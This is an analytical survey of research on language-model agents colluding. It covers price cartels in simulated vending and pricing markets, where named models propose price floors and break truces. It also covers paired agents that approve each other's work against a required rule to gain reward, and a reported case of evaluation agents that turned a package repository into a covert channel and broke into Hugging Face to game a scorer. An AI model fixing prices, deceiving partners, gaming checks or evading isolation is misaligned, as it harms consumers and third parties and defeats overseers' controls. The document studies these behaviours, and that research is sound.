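Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there in February 2026. It persuaded its three rivals, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The fan site Claude World quotes its reaction: "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism reported that the cartel was one of several extreme measures the agent took to beat its competitors.

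Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8, a newer Anthropic model, still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. It also made less money. The company found the same drop in the single-business version, where there are no competitors to collude with, so the loss of cartel profits can't be the whole explanation.

The improvement did not carry over to the next model. In June, Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price collusion in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 described one plan in its reasoning as "technically collusion" and went ahead with it.

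### The price floor that lasted until someone agreed to it

Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the July round. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because each used a human pseudonym. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began to coordinate prices after learning that their vending machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street.

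All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog.

The cut reduced Sol's margin on each bottle from 65 cents to 64. If the three machines had been sharing customers equally, and every customer then chose the cheapest, Sol's profit on drinks would almost have tripled. The actual gain depends on how the simulation models customers, and real ones may not walk to another machine to save a cent. But Sol's behaviour fits the ordinary logic of undercutting. Sol also used the agreement to keep its rivals' prices high while it lowered its own, which is possible only when agents can talk.

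Opus 5 broke the most agreements. Andon Labs counted 11 broken truces for it across all runs, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but it later returned to similar schemes, proposing to set price floors or to divide the products between the machines. Dividing the products is the market division that Lin and colleagues had looked for in Cournot games, but here an agent proposed it in writing.

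The count of broken truces is hard to interpret without knowing how many each agent joined. Breaking 11 out of 12 would be very different from breaking 11 out of 100. Kimi K3 may have broken only one because it was more trustworthy, or because it joined fewer truces.

The final balances don't settle whether treachery paid. TechFeed puts them at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, so the agent with the fewest broken truces finished last. Kimi K3 may simply have been worse at running the business. (Some reports credit Opus 5 with winning the competition on $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a business without rivals.)

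In the year's tests, a model's developer did not reliably predict whether the model would collude. Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier Anthropic models, but Fable 5 proposed them and Opus 5 proposed or joined them. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to collude in June, but its successor proposed a price floor in July. There were only a few runs, and the agents faced different rivals each time, so these changes may partly reflect their opponents.

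### Making an agreement and keeping it

These experiments give much better evidence that LLM agents will make price agreements than that they can keep them. Agents from several developers have proposed or accepted such agreements in writing, without instructions to do so. To show that agents can sustain a cartel, researchers would need to report how long each agreement lasted, how the others responded when one agent broke it, and whether prices ever rose above the competitive level. Andon Labs' count of broken truces includes none of this information. The Arena also has no calculated Nash price, so $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50 might have been a cartel price or close to what competing machines would have charged.

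A broken agreement also doesn't prove that the agents can't collude. Cartels can collapse into price wars and form again, and the word "truce" suggests that some of these agreements ended earlier price wars. If the other agents answered each betrayal with deep price cuts and all of them then returned to a high price, they would be starting to enforce their agreements. If the others kept trusting an agent that had cheated them, its promises would be a way to exploit them, and customers would gain from the lower price.

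The GPT-4 agents of Han and colleagues, by contrast, stayed near the monopoly price even though either could have gained by undercutting the other. This may be partly because they were told in the prompt that the game was not zero-sum and that beating the other player was not the goal. The agents were also two copies of one model from 2023, and they had no other tasks. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made agreements last.

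The length of the game may matter too. In a simple pricing game with a known last round, nobody can punish a firm that cheats in that round, so every firm should undercut in it. Firms then have no reason to keep a promise to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Han and colleagues told their agents only that the game would last several rounds. Agrawal and colleagues stated the current round and the total of 30 in every prompt, and a vending agent's run also ends after a year. LLM agents may not reason this way, but they have less reason to keep their word when the game is short or has a known end.

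Behaviour in a simulated business may not fully carry over to a real one, because an agent that recognises a simulation may assume that nobody can get hurt. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs raised this concern in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises.

An agent that is willing to agree to fix prices is a legal risk to its firm even if it can't keep the agreement, because attempted price-fixing is still unlawful when one party cheats. The owners' liability is still uncertain, but the agents' messages would give a prosecutor written evidence that is missing when agents only watch each other's prices.

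## Does collusion survive when the firms' agents differ?

In most of the pricing experiments so far, the competing agents were copies of each other, with the same model, prompt and view of the market. Tacit collusion is easier for copies, because agents that reason alike are likely to settle on the same price and interpret a price change in the same way. Real competitors would often buy their pricing tools from different suppliers, give them different goals and feed them different data. Keppo and colleagues conclude that such differences usually weaken collusion. Two papers from October 2026 find that the effect depends on which agents are competing.

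### An impatient or badly informed firm

Keppo and colleagues start from the grim trigger and give each firm its own discount factor. In the standard market, a firm keeps to the monopoly price only if its discount factor is at least 0.39. Both firms must pass this test, so one impatient firm is enough to break up the cartel. The threshold falls when the firms aim for a lower price, so a fairly impatient firm may still go along with a small price rise. (The paper proves this for a simpler market with linear demand and only two possible prices.)

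This is a result about impatience more than about difference. Discount factors of 0.60 and 0.95 are far apart, yet both firms would pass.

Poor data weakens the threat of punishment, because a firm can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. If firm *i* undercuts and its rival *j* notices with probability ρ, firm *i* keeps to the high price only if

$$\delta_i \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^{D}-\pi^{M}}{\pi^{D}-\pi^{M}+\rho_j\,(\pi^{M}-\pi^{N})}$$

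If the rival notices every price cut, the minimum discount factor needed to deter a firm from cutting its price remains 0.39. It rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half of the cuts and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. Noticing one in 25 is enough to deter a firm with a discount factor of 0.95, so in theory, collusion between patient firms breaks down only when a rival misses almost every cut.

### What happened with DeepSeek-R1

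Keppo and colleagues ran their experiments in the standard logit market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that they could run on their own machines. In each prompt, they asked the agent to maximize discounted profit and stated a discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. A run ended after 1,000 periods, or earlier if all prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, which the researchers call convergence. Each row of the table covers 10 runs.

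| Sellers | Average price | Rise over 1.47 | Periods to converge | Paper's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 159 | Low |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 | High |
| Patient and myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 | Medium |
| Unequal data | 1.58 | 7% | 151 | Medium |
| Patient and frozen Q-learner | 1.51* | 2% | Never | Low |
| Patient and adaptive Q-learner | 1.58* | 8% | Never | Low |
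| Large and small model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 | High |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 208 | High |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 542 | Medium |
| Five patient | 1.51* | 3% | Never | Low |

*The lowest price in the final period, averaged over runs.

For two sellers, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the Nash price, so a rise of 22 percent covers most of that gap. The myopic pair is the most useful comparison because its prices were almost exactly the Nash price. The same model can therefore find the competitive price when its prompt gives no weight to future profits, which makes it less likely that the patient pair charged 1.80 by mistake. Fish and colleagues had seen no effect from a mild hint of impatience, but a discount factor of 0 is far more extreme.

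Replacing one patient agent with a myopic one removed a little over half of the price rise, and replacing the other removed the rest. The mixed pair's price of 1.62 is close to 1.64, the average price of the two matched pairs. We would expect this if each agent's impatience lowered prices by itself and the mismatch had no additional effect.

Theory predicts a larger fall, since no threat can deter a firm that ignores the future. But a patient firm has another reason to charge more than the Nash price. If the myopic firm always chooses the most profitable reply to its rival's last price, the logit formula implies that the patient firm does best to charge about 1.64 and let the other follow at about 1.55. This pattern, which economists call price leadership, puts the average price 8 percent above the Nash level without any threats. The leader earns 0.237 per period, slightly more than the 0.223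 under ordinary competition, and the follower earns 0.295. In the mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. Much of the 10 percent may therefore come from price leadership rather than a weakened cartel.

### Why 8 percent is "low" and 7 percent "medium"

The ratings depend on convergence as well as price. Keppo and colleagues rate the pair with unequal data as medium at 7 percent because it converged in about 151 periods. They rate the pair with an adaptive Q-learner as low at 8 percent because the agent never converged with the Q-learner. Customers would not have been better off with the lower-rated pair. The 8 percent is based on the lower of its two final prices, so the average of the two was at least as high.

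For these runs, the researchers first trained Q-learners against each other. They then paired one with an LLM agent and either froze the Q-learner's table of values or let it keep learning. They argue that Q-learners can't interpret an LLM agent's cooperative price signals. A simpler explanation is that a Q-learner does badly with any unfamiliar partner, as Calvano and colleagues found when they paired Q-learners from different training sessions. Also, 1,000 periods is very little time for a Q-learner to adapt.

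### Less data and smaller models

In the unequal-data runs, one agent saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. Keppo and colleagues describe a run in which the less informed agent set a price of 1.60 early on and stayed there. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, got no response and eventually settled at 1.55.

They attribute this to the fact that the less informed agent could not detect price cuts. But demand in this market has no random element, so a seller can detect a large cut from its own sales. For example, when both sellers charge the monopoly price, a rival's most profitable cut would take about 40 percent of the other seller's customers. The less informed agent could see its own sales, although it did not know the demand curve and might have misread them.

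Keppo and colleagues also did not test two agents that both lacked the rival's prices, so their result can't separate the effect of unequal data from that of scarce data. Bichler and colleagues ran this comparison in the same logit market, with agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Hiding the rival's prices from each agent roughly halved the price index. Replacing the period-by-period record with a summary had about the same effect, and doing both lowered prices further. Letting the agent state probabilities instead of a single price made no such difference. With only five runs per version, the sizes of these effects are rough, but scarce data seems to be enough to lower prices even when it is equally scarce for both agents.

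Keppo and colleagues see their result on data as support for the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which restricted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. The experiment supports the settlement only indirectly, because it hid posted prices, which competitors can often see.

Differences in model size did little to help customers. When the researchers paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices took more than twice as long to converge but ended almost as high. In one run, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices before settling between 1.80 and 1.85. The larger model then moved to 1.75, just below that range. The same developer trained both models with the same method, so they differ less than most firms' agents would.

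### Three, four and five sellers

The percentages for larger markets understate the price rises. Keppo and colleagues measure every price against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls as competition increases with more sellers. The logit formula gives a Nash price of 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured from those prices, the rises are 46, 23 and 15 percent, rather than 36, 11 and 3 percent.

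Three sellers did not find it harder to collude than two. Their average price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, although the agents could also have chosen it because it is a round number. Prices were much lower with four or five sellers, and four took far longer to converge. This broadly fits the usual theory that cartels weaken as they grow. But five sellers still priced well above the competitive level, so the paper's conclusion that collusion fails to emerge among five is true only in the sense that their prices did not converge.

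### GPT-5-mini and an instruction to avoid collusion

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main pairings with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. They then told the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how.

| Pairing | Average price | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Patient and myopic | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Unequal data | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Two myopic | 1.05 | 1.03 |

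They report that the pattern from DeepSeek-R1 holds, because the matched patient pair again charged the most. The pattern holds for prices but probably not for profits. A price of 2.31 is far above the monopoly price of 1.925 and drives many customers away. If both sellers charged it, each would earn about 0.239, barely more than under competition. If both charged 2.00, each would earn 0.333, close to the monopoly profit. The pair with one patient and one myopic agent therefore seems to have colluded more successfully, if either pair colluded at all.

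The myopic pair also priced oddly. At a price of 1.05, each seller earned about a tenth of the Nash profit, and either could have more than tripled its profit immediately by charging 1.33, as an agent that cares only about today's profit should have done. DeepSeek-R1 priced sensibly with a discount factor of 0, but GPT-5-mini did not, so GPT-5-mini's results are weaker evidence about patience.

The instruction to avoid collusion sharply lowered the patient agents' prices, and Keppo and colleagues call it remarkably effective. It made little difference to the myopic pair, whose prices were already close to cost. Only the pair with unequal data ended near the Nash price. In the other pairings, agents priced so low that they lost about nine-tenths of the profit they would have earned under ordinary competition. Few firms would keep an instruction with that effect, and a regulator would struggle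 to check that a firm was using it.

The written ban tested by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, by contrast, made little difference. The task may explain some of this, because an agent that sets prices can obey a ban by charging less, whereas their agents had to stop specialising. The models and the wording also differed, so relying on either result for a different product would be unwise.

### Four sellers from four companies

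Firms that choose different suppliers will often end up with models from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, by Jun Yeong Lee, tests such a mix with four sellers and the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The market is the standard logit one, and the prompt is a shortened version of the profit prompt. Lee ran 11 combinations of models, which had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods.

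Lee also let every run continue to the end, because a trial had shown that stopping when prices converged would miss later changes, and would miss more of them for some models than for others. Keppo and colleagues stopped their runs at convergence, so some of their prices might have changed again if the runs had continued.

The table gives the profit index and a similar index for buyers, based on consumer surplus, that is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the Nash price. The "unmixed" columns show the average of the same models' results in markets where all agents used one model.

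| Sellers | Profit index | Unmixed | Buyers' index | Unmixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 0.21 | |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | −0.19 | |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 0.76 | |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | −0.11 | |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
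| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

In 14 of the 20 GPT-only runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, so GPT's negative profit index does not mean that it competed. Prices converged in none of the 20 runs. They also converged in only 6 of the 60 mixed runs in which two of the four sellers were GPT, compared with 50 of the 60 that paired the other three models with one another.

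Gemini is the model that raises prices. It opened at 3.00 in every run, and Claude opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods as sellers responded to each other's cuts, DeepSeek most often. After that, Gemini and Claude almost stopped adjusting. When a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their price in the next period only about a fifth of the time. Prices therefore tended to stay at the level they had reached by then, which was usually higher if Gemini was in the market.

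The sellers that raised prices did not keep most of the profit. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek earned a profit index of 0.87, while Gemini earned 0.59. DeepSeek sellers earned only 0.24 when they competed only with each other, so they gained a great deal from competing with Gemini. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, except that Claude (0.16) was ahead of DeepSeek (0.12).

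This is price leadership again, and it complicates liability. The firm that raised the price gained relatively little from it, while the firm that gained the most did no more than charge slightly less than its rivals.

The evidence for any single combination is weak. None of the seven mixed markets differs significantly from its unmixed average on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The most convincing result is the fall in profit in the market with all four models, which was almost the same in two batches of runs and passes a secondary test. The result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between the batches.

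### The same model with different information

Bichler and colleagues varied the agents' information instead of their developer. In their winner-takes-all market, a unit costs 0.10 to make and buyers will pay up to 0.36. They paired two agents built on Gemini 3 Flash. One saw the full price record, and the other received a summary and stated probabilities for each price.

When both agents could see their rival's prices, prices settled near the 0.36 ceiling after about 45 periods. In the last 100 periods, the full-record agent always charged 0.36. The summary agent matched it two-thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, 0.347, and won every customer in those periods. The full-record agent did not retaliate, and the summary agent earned 66 percent of the profit.

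Bichler and colleagues then hid the full-record agent's prices from the summary agent. The summary agent could no longer undercut precisely, and prices moved in cycles around an average of 0.26, but it still earned 71 percent of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", in which one agent keeps returning to a high price and another takes the sales by pricing just below it. With other pairings and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the full-record agent sometimes took most of the profit instead. Each of these markets ran only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

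The experiments with older kinds of pricing software also complicate the claim that mixing algorithms prevents coordination. One simple rule raised its price one step after a period with a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. An LLM agent matched this rule's price from period 3 onwards, so both kept making sales and the rule kept raising its price. By period 21 both were charging the ceiling. This was also a single run, but it shows that an LLM agent and a very different program can reach a high price without either learning to interpret the other's signals.

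Collusion was harder to sustain with learning algorithms. One algorithm, which could work out what every price would have earned, priced just below the LLM agent and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. The LLM agent eventually abandoned its high price. Against four slower algorithms, including Exp3, a standard trial-and-error method, summary agents did the undercutting. They earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit over 2,000 periods, with 10 runs against each algorithm. Firms would have a reason to buy such agents even if prices stayed fairly low.

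### Whether variety protects buyers

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage firms to use different algorithms. Lee's results give this little support, since the average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, and the difference was not significant. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found similar levels of collusion whether or not two competing models came from the same company.

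Buyers, however, did better on average in mixed markets. Averaging the rows of Lee's table gives a buyers' index of 0.55 in mixed markets and 0.17 in unmixed ones, though Lee did not test this difference. No mixed market was noticeably worse for buyers than its unmixed average, and most were better. The two measures disagree because the GPT-only market and some Gemini-only runs had prices above the monopoly level, which hurt buyers without enriching sellers. A few mixed runs with GPT had average prices below cost, which real firms could not sustain. The market with all four models had no such runs, and half of its runs ended near the Nash price.

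Bichler and colleagues also found that prices in markets of three fell almost to the competitive level when there was at least one full-record agent and one summary agent. But similar summary agents also compete hard against copies of themselves, so they may have caused the low prices, rather than the mixing. When all the agents were full-record, three averaged 0.26 and four charged the full 0.36, which conflicts with the finding of Keppo and colleagues that four sellers do worse than three.

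The effect of a policy encouraging variety would therefore depend on which models firms used before. In Lee's data, a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had a buyers' index of 0.32. Buyers would gain from that mixture if all four sellers had previously used Gemini, but their index would fall by more than half if all four had used DeepSeek.

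## Do language-model agents collude outside markets?

Agents can cooperate in ways that harm others without setting a price. For example, two agents might approve each other's work without reading it, which harms whoever relies on the approval. Most research on cooperation between LLM agents uses small abstract games, but in 2026 researchers began to test agents that check each other's work.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

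In a repeated matrix game, two players choose between the same few options each round, and a table gives their payoffs for each combination of choices. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Each player earned 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player earned 0.

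The researchers also matched GPT-4 with a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection, which resembles the grim trigger, a threat of permanent retaliation that can sustain a cartel. But when they told GPT-4 beforehand that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which is exploitation rather than punishment. GPT-4 started cooperating again when told that the other player could make mistakes.

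Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates also shifted between versions. The rate for OpenAI's "mini" models fell from 50.3 percent to 6.3 percent between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent.

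These models knew that the game would last ten rounds, so in theory they should have defected throughout. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. Models that know when a game will end therefore don't always defect from the start, which weakens one reason to expect LLM cartels to fail in short games.

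A cartel also needs members that respond to cheating. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models tended to cooperate much less after a betrayal. A Llama model tuned only to follow instructions cooperated as much as before or more, so an agent like it could join a cartel but not enforce one.

Cooperation in these games is at most one part of collusion, because it harms no one outside the game. The prompt also gives the payoff for every combination of choices, whereas a pricing agent has to discover that restraint is profitable.

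### Cooperation that harms others

In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used two games in which collusion hurts other players, one based on bluffing and the other on managing a shared resource. They offered agents a secret tool for colluding and described it as unfair and harmful to others. The agents still used it when it gave them an advantage. This is evidence only that the agents were willing to collude, since they did not have to work out how.

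Agents that exchange text could also hide messages in it. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* treats this as one of three basic collusion strategies.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *PROVE* a July 2026 case with a real victim, the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in an internal security evaluation from one another, but they turned a package repository into a shared message board. They then coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face without any human directing them. An independent investigation found that they were trying to make the evaluation's scoring program pass tasks that were impossible to solve. The most detailed experiments on collusion outside markets also start from an impossible requirement.

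### Two agents that check each other's work

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) paired agents for ten rounds of work. In each round, each agent did its own task, such as testing Python code, querying a database or extracting records. The two agents then exchanged messages, and each accepted or rejected the other's work.

The rule allows an agent to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete log of tool calls. These logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a Polish newspaper report on the study. Each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, so the complete log never arrives and an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

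The reward favours accepting. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct, and the agents solved 85 to 94 percent of their tasks. After each round, the program tells them their points and whether each verdict was right. They then write private reflections, which stay in their memory. If 87 percent of the work is correct, an agent can expect to earn:

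| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Agent rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Across ten models, both agents accepted in at least one round in 94 percent of the sequences, and in 66 percent of all rounds. Rzeczpospolita adds that joint rule-breaking became the norm in 79 percent of cases. Luo and colleagues recalculated the rates for each model from the published transcripts of 10 of the 50 task sequences:

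| Model | Rounds in which both accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

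Luo and colleagues point out that the pressure to accept work grows with competence, because an agent that rejects good work learns more often that it was wrong. The table loosely fits this, since the five models that solved the most tasks all broke the rule together in at least 68 percent of rounds, and only one of the other five reached that rate.

Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to joint acceptance:

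- **Open agreement.** The agents discuss the problem and promise to accept each other's work. Gemini 3.7 Flash took this route in 90 percent of its runs.
- **Imitation.** One agent accepts without the log and earns points, and its partner then does the same. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5 percent.
- **Silent parallel choice.** Both agents decide separately to set the rule aside. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 68 percent of cases.

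In a private reflection, one agent that had lost points for rejecting wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. Luo and colleagues report that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that was still rejecting wrote such a reflection, it accepted in the next round 64 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent after other reflections.

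### Collusion or a badly designed reward?

In the payoff table, an agent earns more by accepting, whatever its partner does. Unlike a cartel member, it has no reason to betray its partner. Because the pair needs no punishment to keep cooperating, this is not collusion by Harrington's definition.

The agents' behaviour also depends little on their partners. Luo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule and paired it with an untrained one. The untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0 percent of its verdicts, against 72.5 percent when its partner was also untrained. For this model, at least, the joint rule-breaking seems to be mostly two agents responding separately to the same reward.

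But the reward only partly excuses the agents. Their instructions were to maximise their points "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the rule took priority. Rzeczpospolita quotes a Qwen3.8 agent that recognised it should reject, called the instruction only a guideline and accepted anyway so it could earn more.

The approvals were also nearly useless to anyone relying on them. About one in seven of the untrained Qwen agents' approvals went to incorrect work, close to the 13 percent error rate across all the work. Following the rule would have been little better, since the agents would have rejected everything. *Colosseum* (2026) presents a method for auditing teams of agents that checks for coordinated action, not just talk, and measures the damage to the team's assigned task. The damage here is clear, but there is no coordination when both agents silently reach the same decision.

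Control conditions help separate the explanations. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, removed the reward from the game and tested 15 pairs from each of three models. No pair jointly accepted in any of its ten rounds, so the impossible rule alone does not produce the behaviour. Rzeczpospolita reports that Shi, Zhang and Yang found that erasing the agents' memory also eliminated the behaviour.

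The researchers also gave agents points simply for accepting. If the agents acted only to gain points, this should have made them accept more, but Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of joint acceptance fell from 72 percent to zero. The newspaper's explanation is that agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as judging the work accurately. That is plausible, though a reward for approving anything may also have looked like a bribe or a test.

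It seems reasonable to call the open agreements collusion, since two human inspectors who promised to pass each other's work would be colluding even if their bonus scheme encouraged it. The silent parallel choices are better described as a shared failure to follow instructions, and imitation falls somewhere between the two.

### After the reward ends

Cahyono asked what keeps this behaviour going once it has started. He used only code-checking tasks and allowed two messages per agent. The program saved each pair's history as soon as both agents had accepted in two rounds, then resumed that history several times with one thing changed each time. Each model contributed 15 histories, and most of the continuations lasted five rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which both agents accepted:

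| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, not explained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
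| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Ending the reward barely changed the agents' behavior, even when every round opened with a notice that it had ended. But when Cahyono took histories from before the first joint acceptance and changed the rule to allow summaries, nearly all the agents immediately switched from rejecting to accepting, so they were not simply repeating their last move.

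The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. With 87 percent of the work correct, an agent now earns 7.4 if both accept and 2.6 if both reject, but it would earn 10.0 by rejecting while its partner accepts. Pairs that keep accepting under the penalty are therefore cooperating in a way that the original game never required. However, they may simply have been slow to notice the penalty, because this test lasted only four rounds and GPT-6-Luna mostly stopped once a message named the violation. A better test would make one agent start rejecting and see whether the other stopped accepting.

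### New partners and old memories

Cahyono replaced one agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, but the experienced agent still accepted in most of its verdicts (73 percent for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini). Q-learners, by contrast, lose most of their coordination when paired with an unfamiliar rival. Cahyono explains that the LLM agent has learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence regardless of who sent it. This supports the view that the agents were responding separately, although GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often with the newcomer than with their old partners.

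If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. GPT-6-Luna pairs reached two joint acceptances within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents started afresh. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15, and DeepSeek pairs did so in every run under both conditions. Joint acceptance also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model.

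Wiping both agents' memories while the reward was off ended joint acceptance. Removing only the past messages between the agents cut the joint acceptance rate to zero for GPT-6-Luna and 45 percent for Gemini, but left it at 100 percent for DeepSeek. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five rounds gradually stopped accepting as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory.

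*The Memory Curse* (2026) presents evidence that longer memory can reduce cooperation in social dilemmas, although the effect varies widely by model and game. In one game, Llama 4 Scout always cooperated with no history, almost never with one round of history, almost always with three rounds and never with five. The content of an agent's memory may matter more than its length, and Cahyono's agents remembered earning points for breaking a rule.

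### Repairing the cause

The most direct remedy is to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told agents they could now send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. Agents that had been approving each other's work accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini, so they had not become committed to approving whatever their partner did.

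A workable rule may not be enough for every model. When Luo and colleagues let untrained Qwen agents send complete logs, the agents did so only about half the time, by a strict check. The published averages imply that the agents accepted incorrect work in about 9 percent of verdicts, only slightly less than the 10.5 percent when the logs could not fit.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents, rewarding each verdict according to whether the log had arrived and penalising any acceptance without it, even if the work was correct. Training on 192 six-round interactions cut joint acceptance from 65 percent to 1 percent on new tasks, with no detectable loss of skill. The trained agents still accepted 92 percent of the time when the complete log arrived, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. However, training and testing used the same kind of game, so the agents may not follow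 other rules any better.

### How far the behaviour spreads

Breaking one rule together did not make the agents generally dishonest, and their behaviour was far from the secretive cooperation that safety researchers have in mind. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether it had received the complete log, and a truthful "no" lost its partner 10 points. Colluding agents gave 60 answers, and none was a lie. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval as a favour, agents accepted incorrect work in 2 of 27 cases.

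Persistence also varied by task. Telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had ended cut joint acceptance to 1 round in 25 on database searches, compared with 56 percent on code, although only five histories were available.

Cahyono also tried replacing an agent in the pricing market of Fish and colleagues. In three of five markets, both GPT-6-Luna agents settled in a band around the monopoly price and stayed there for all 30 periods that followed, counted across the three markets. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price. When a new agent took over one firm, both prices were in the band in only 9 of 30 periods. But customers did not benefit, because the new agents started near the highest price mentioned in the prompt, which was well above the monopoly price.

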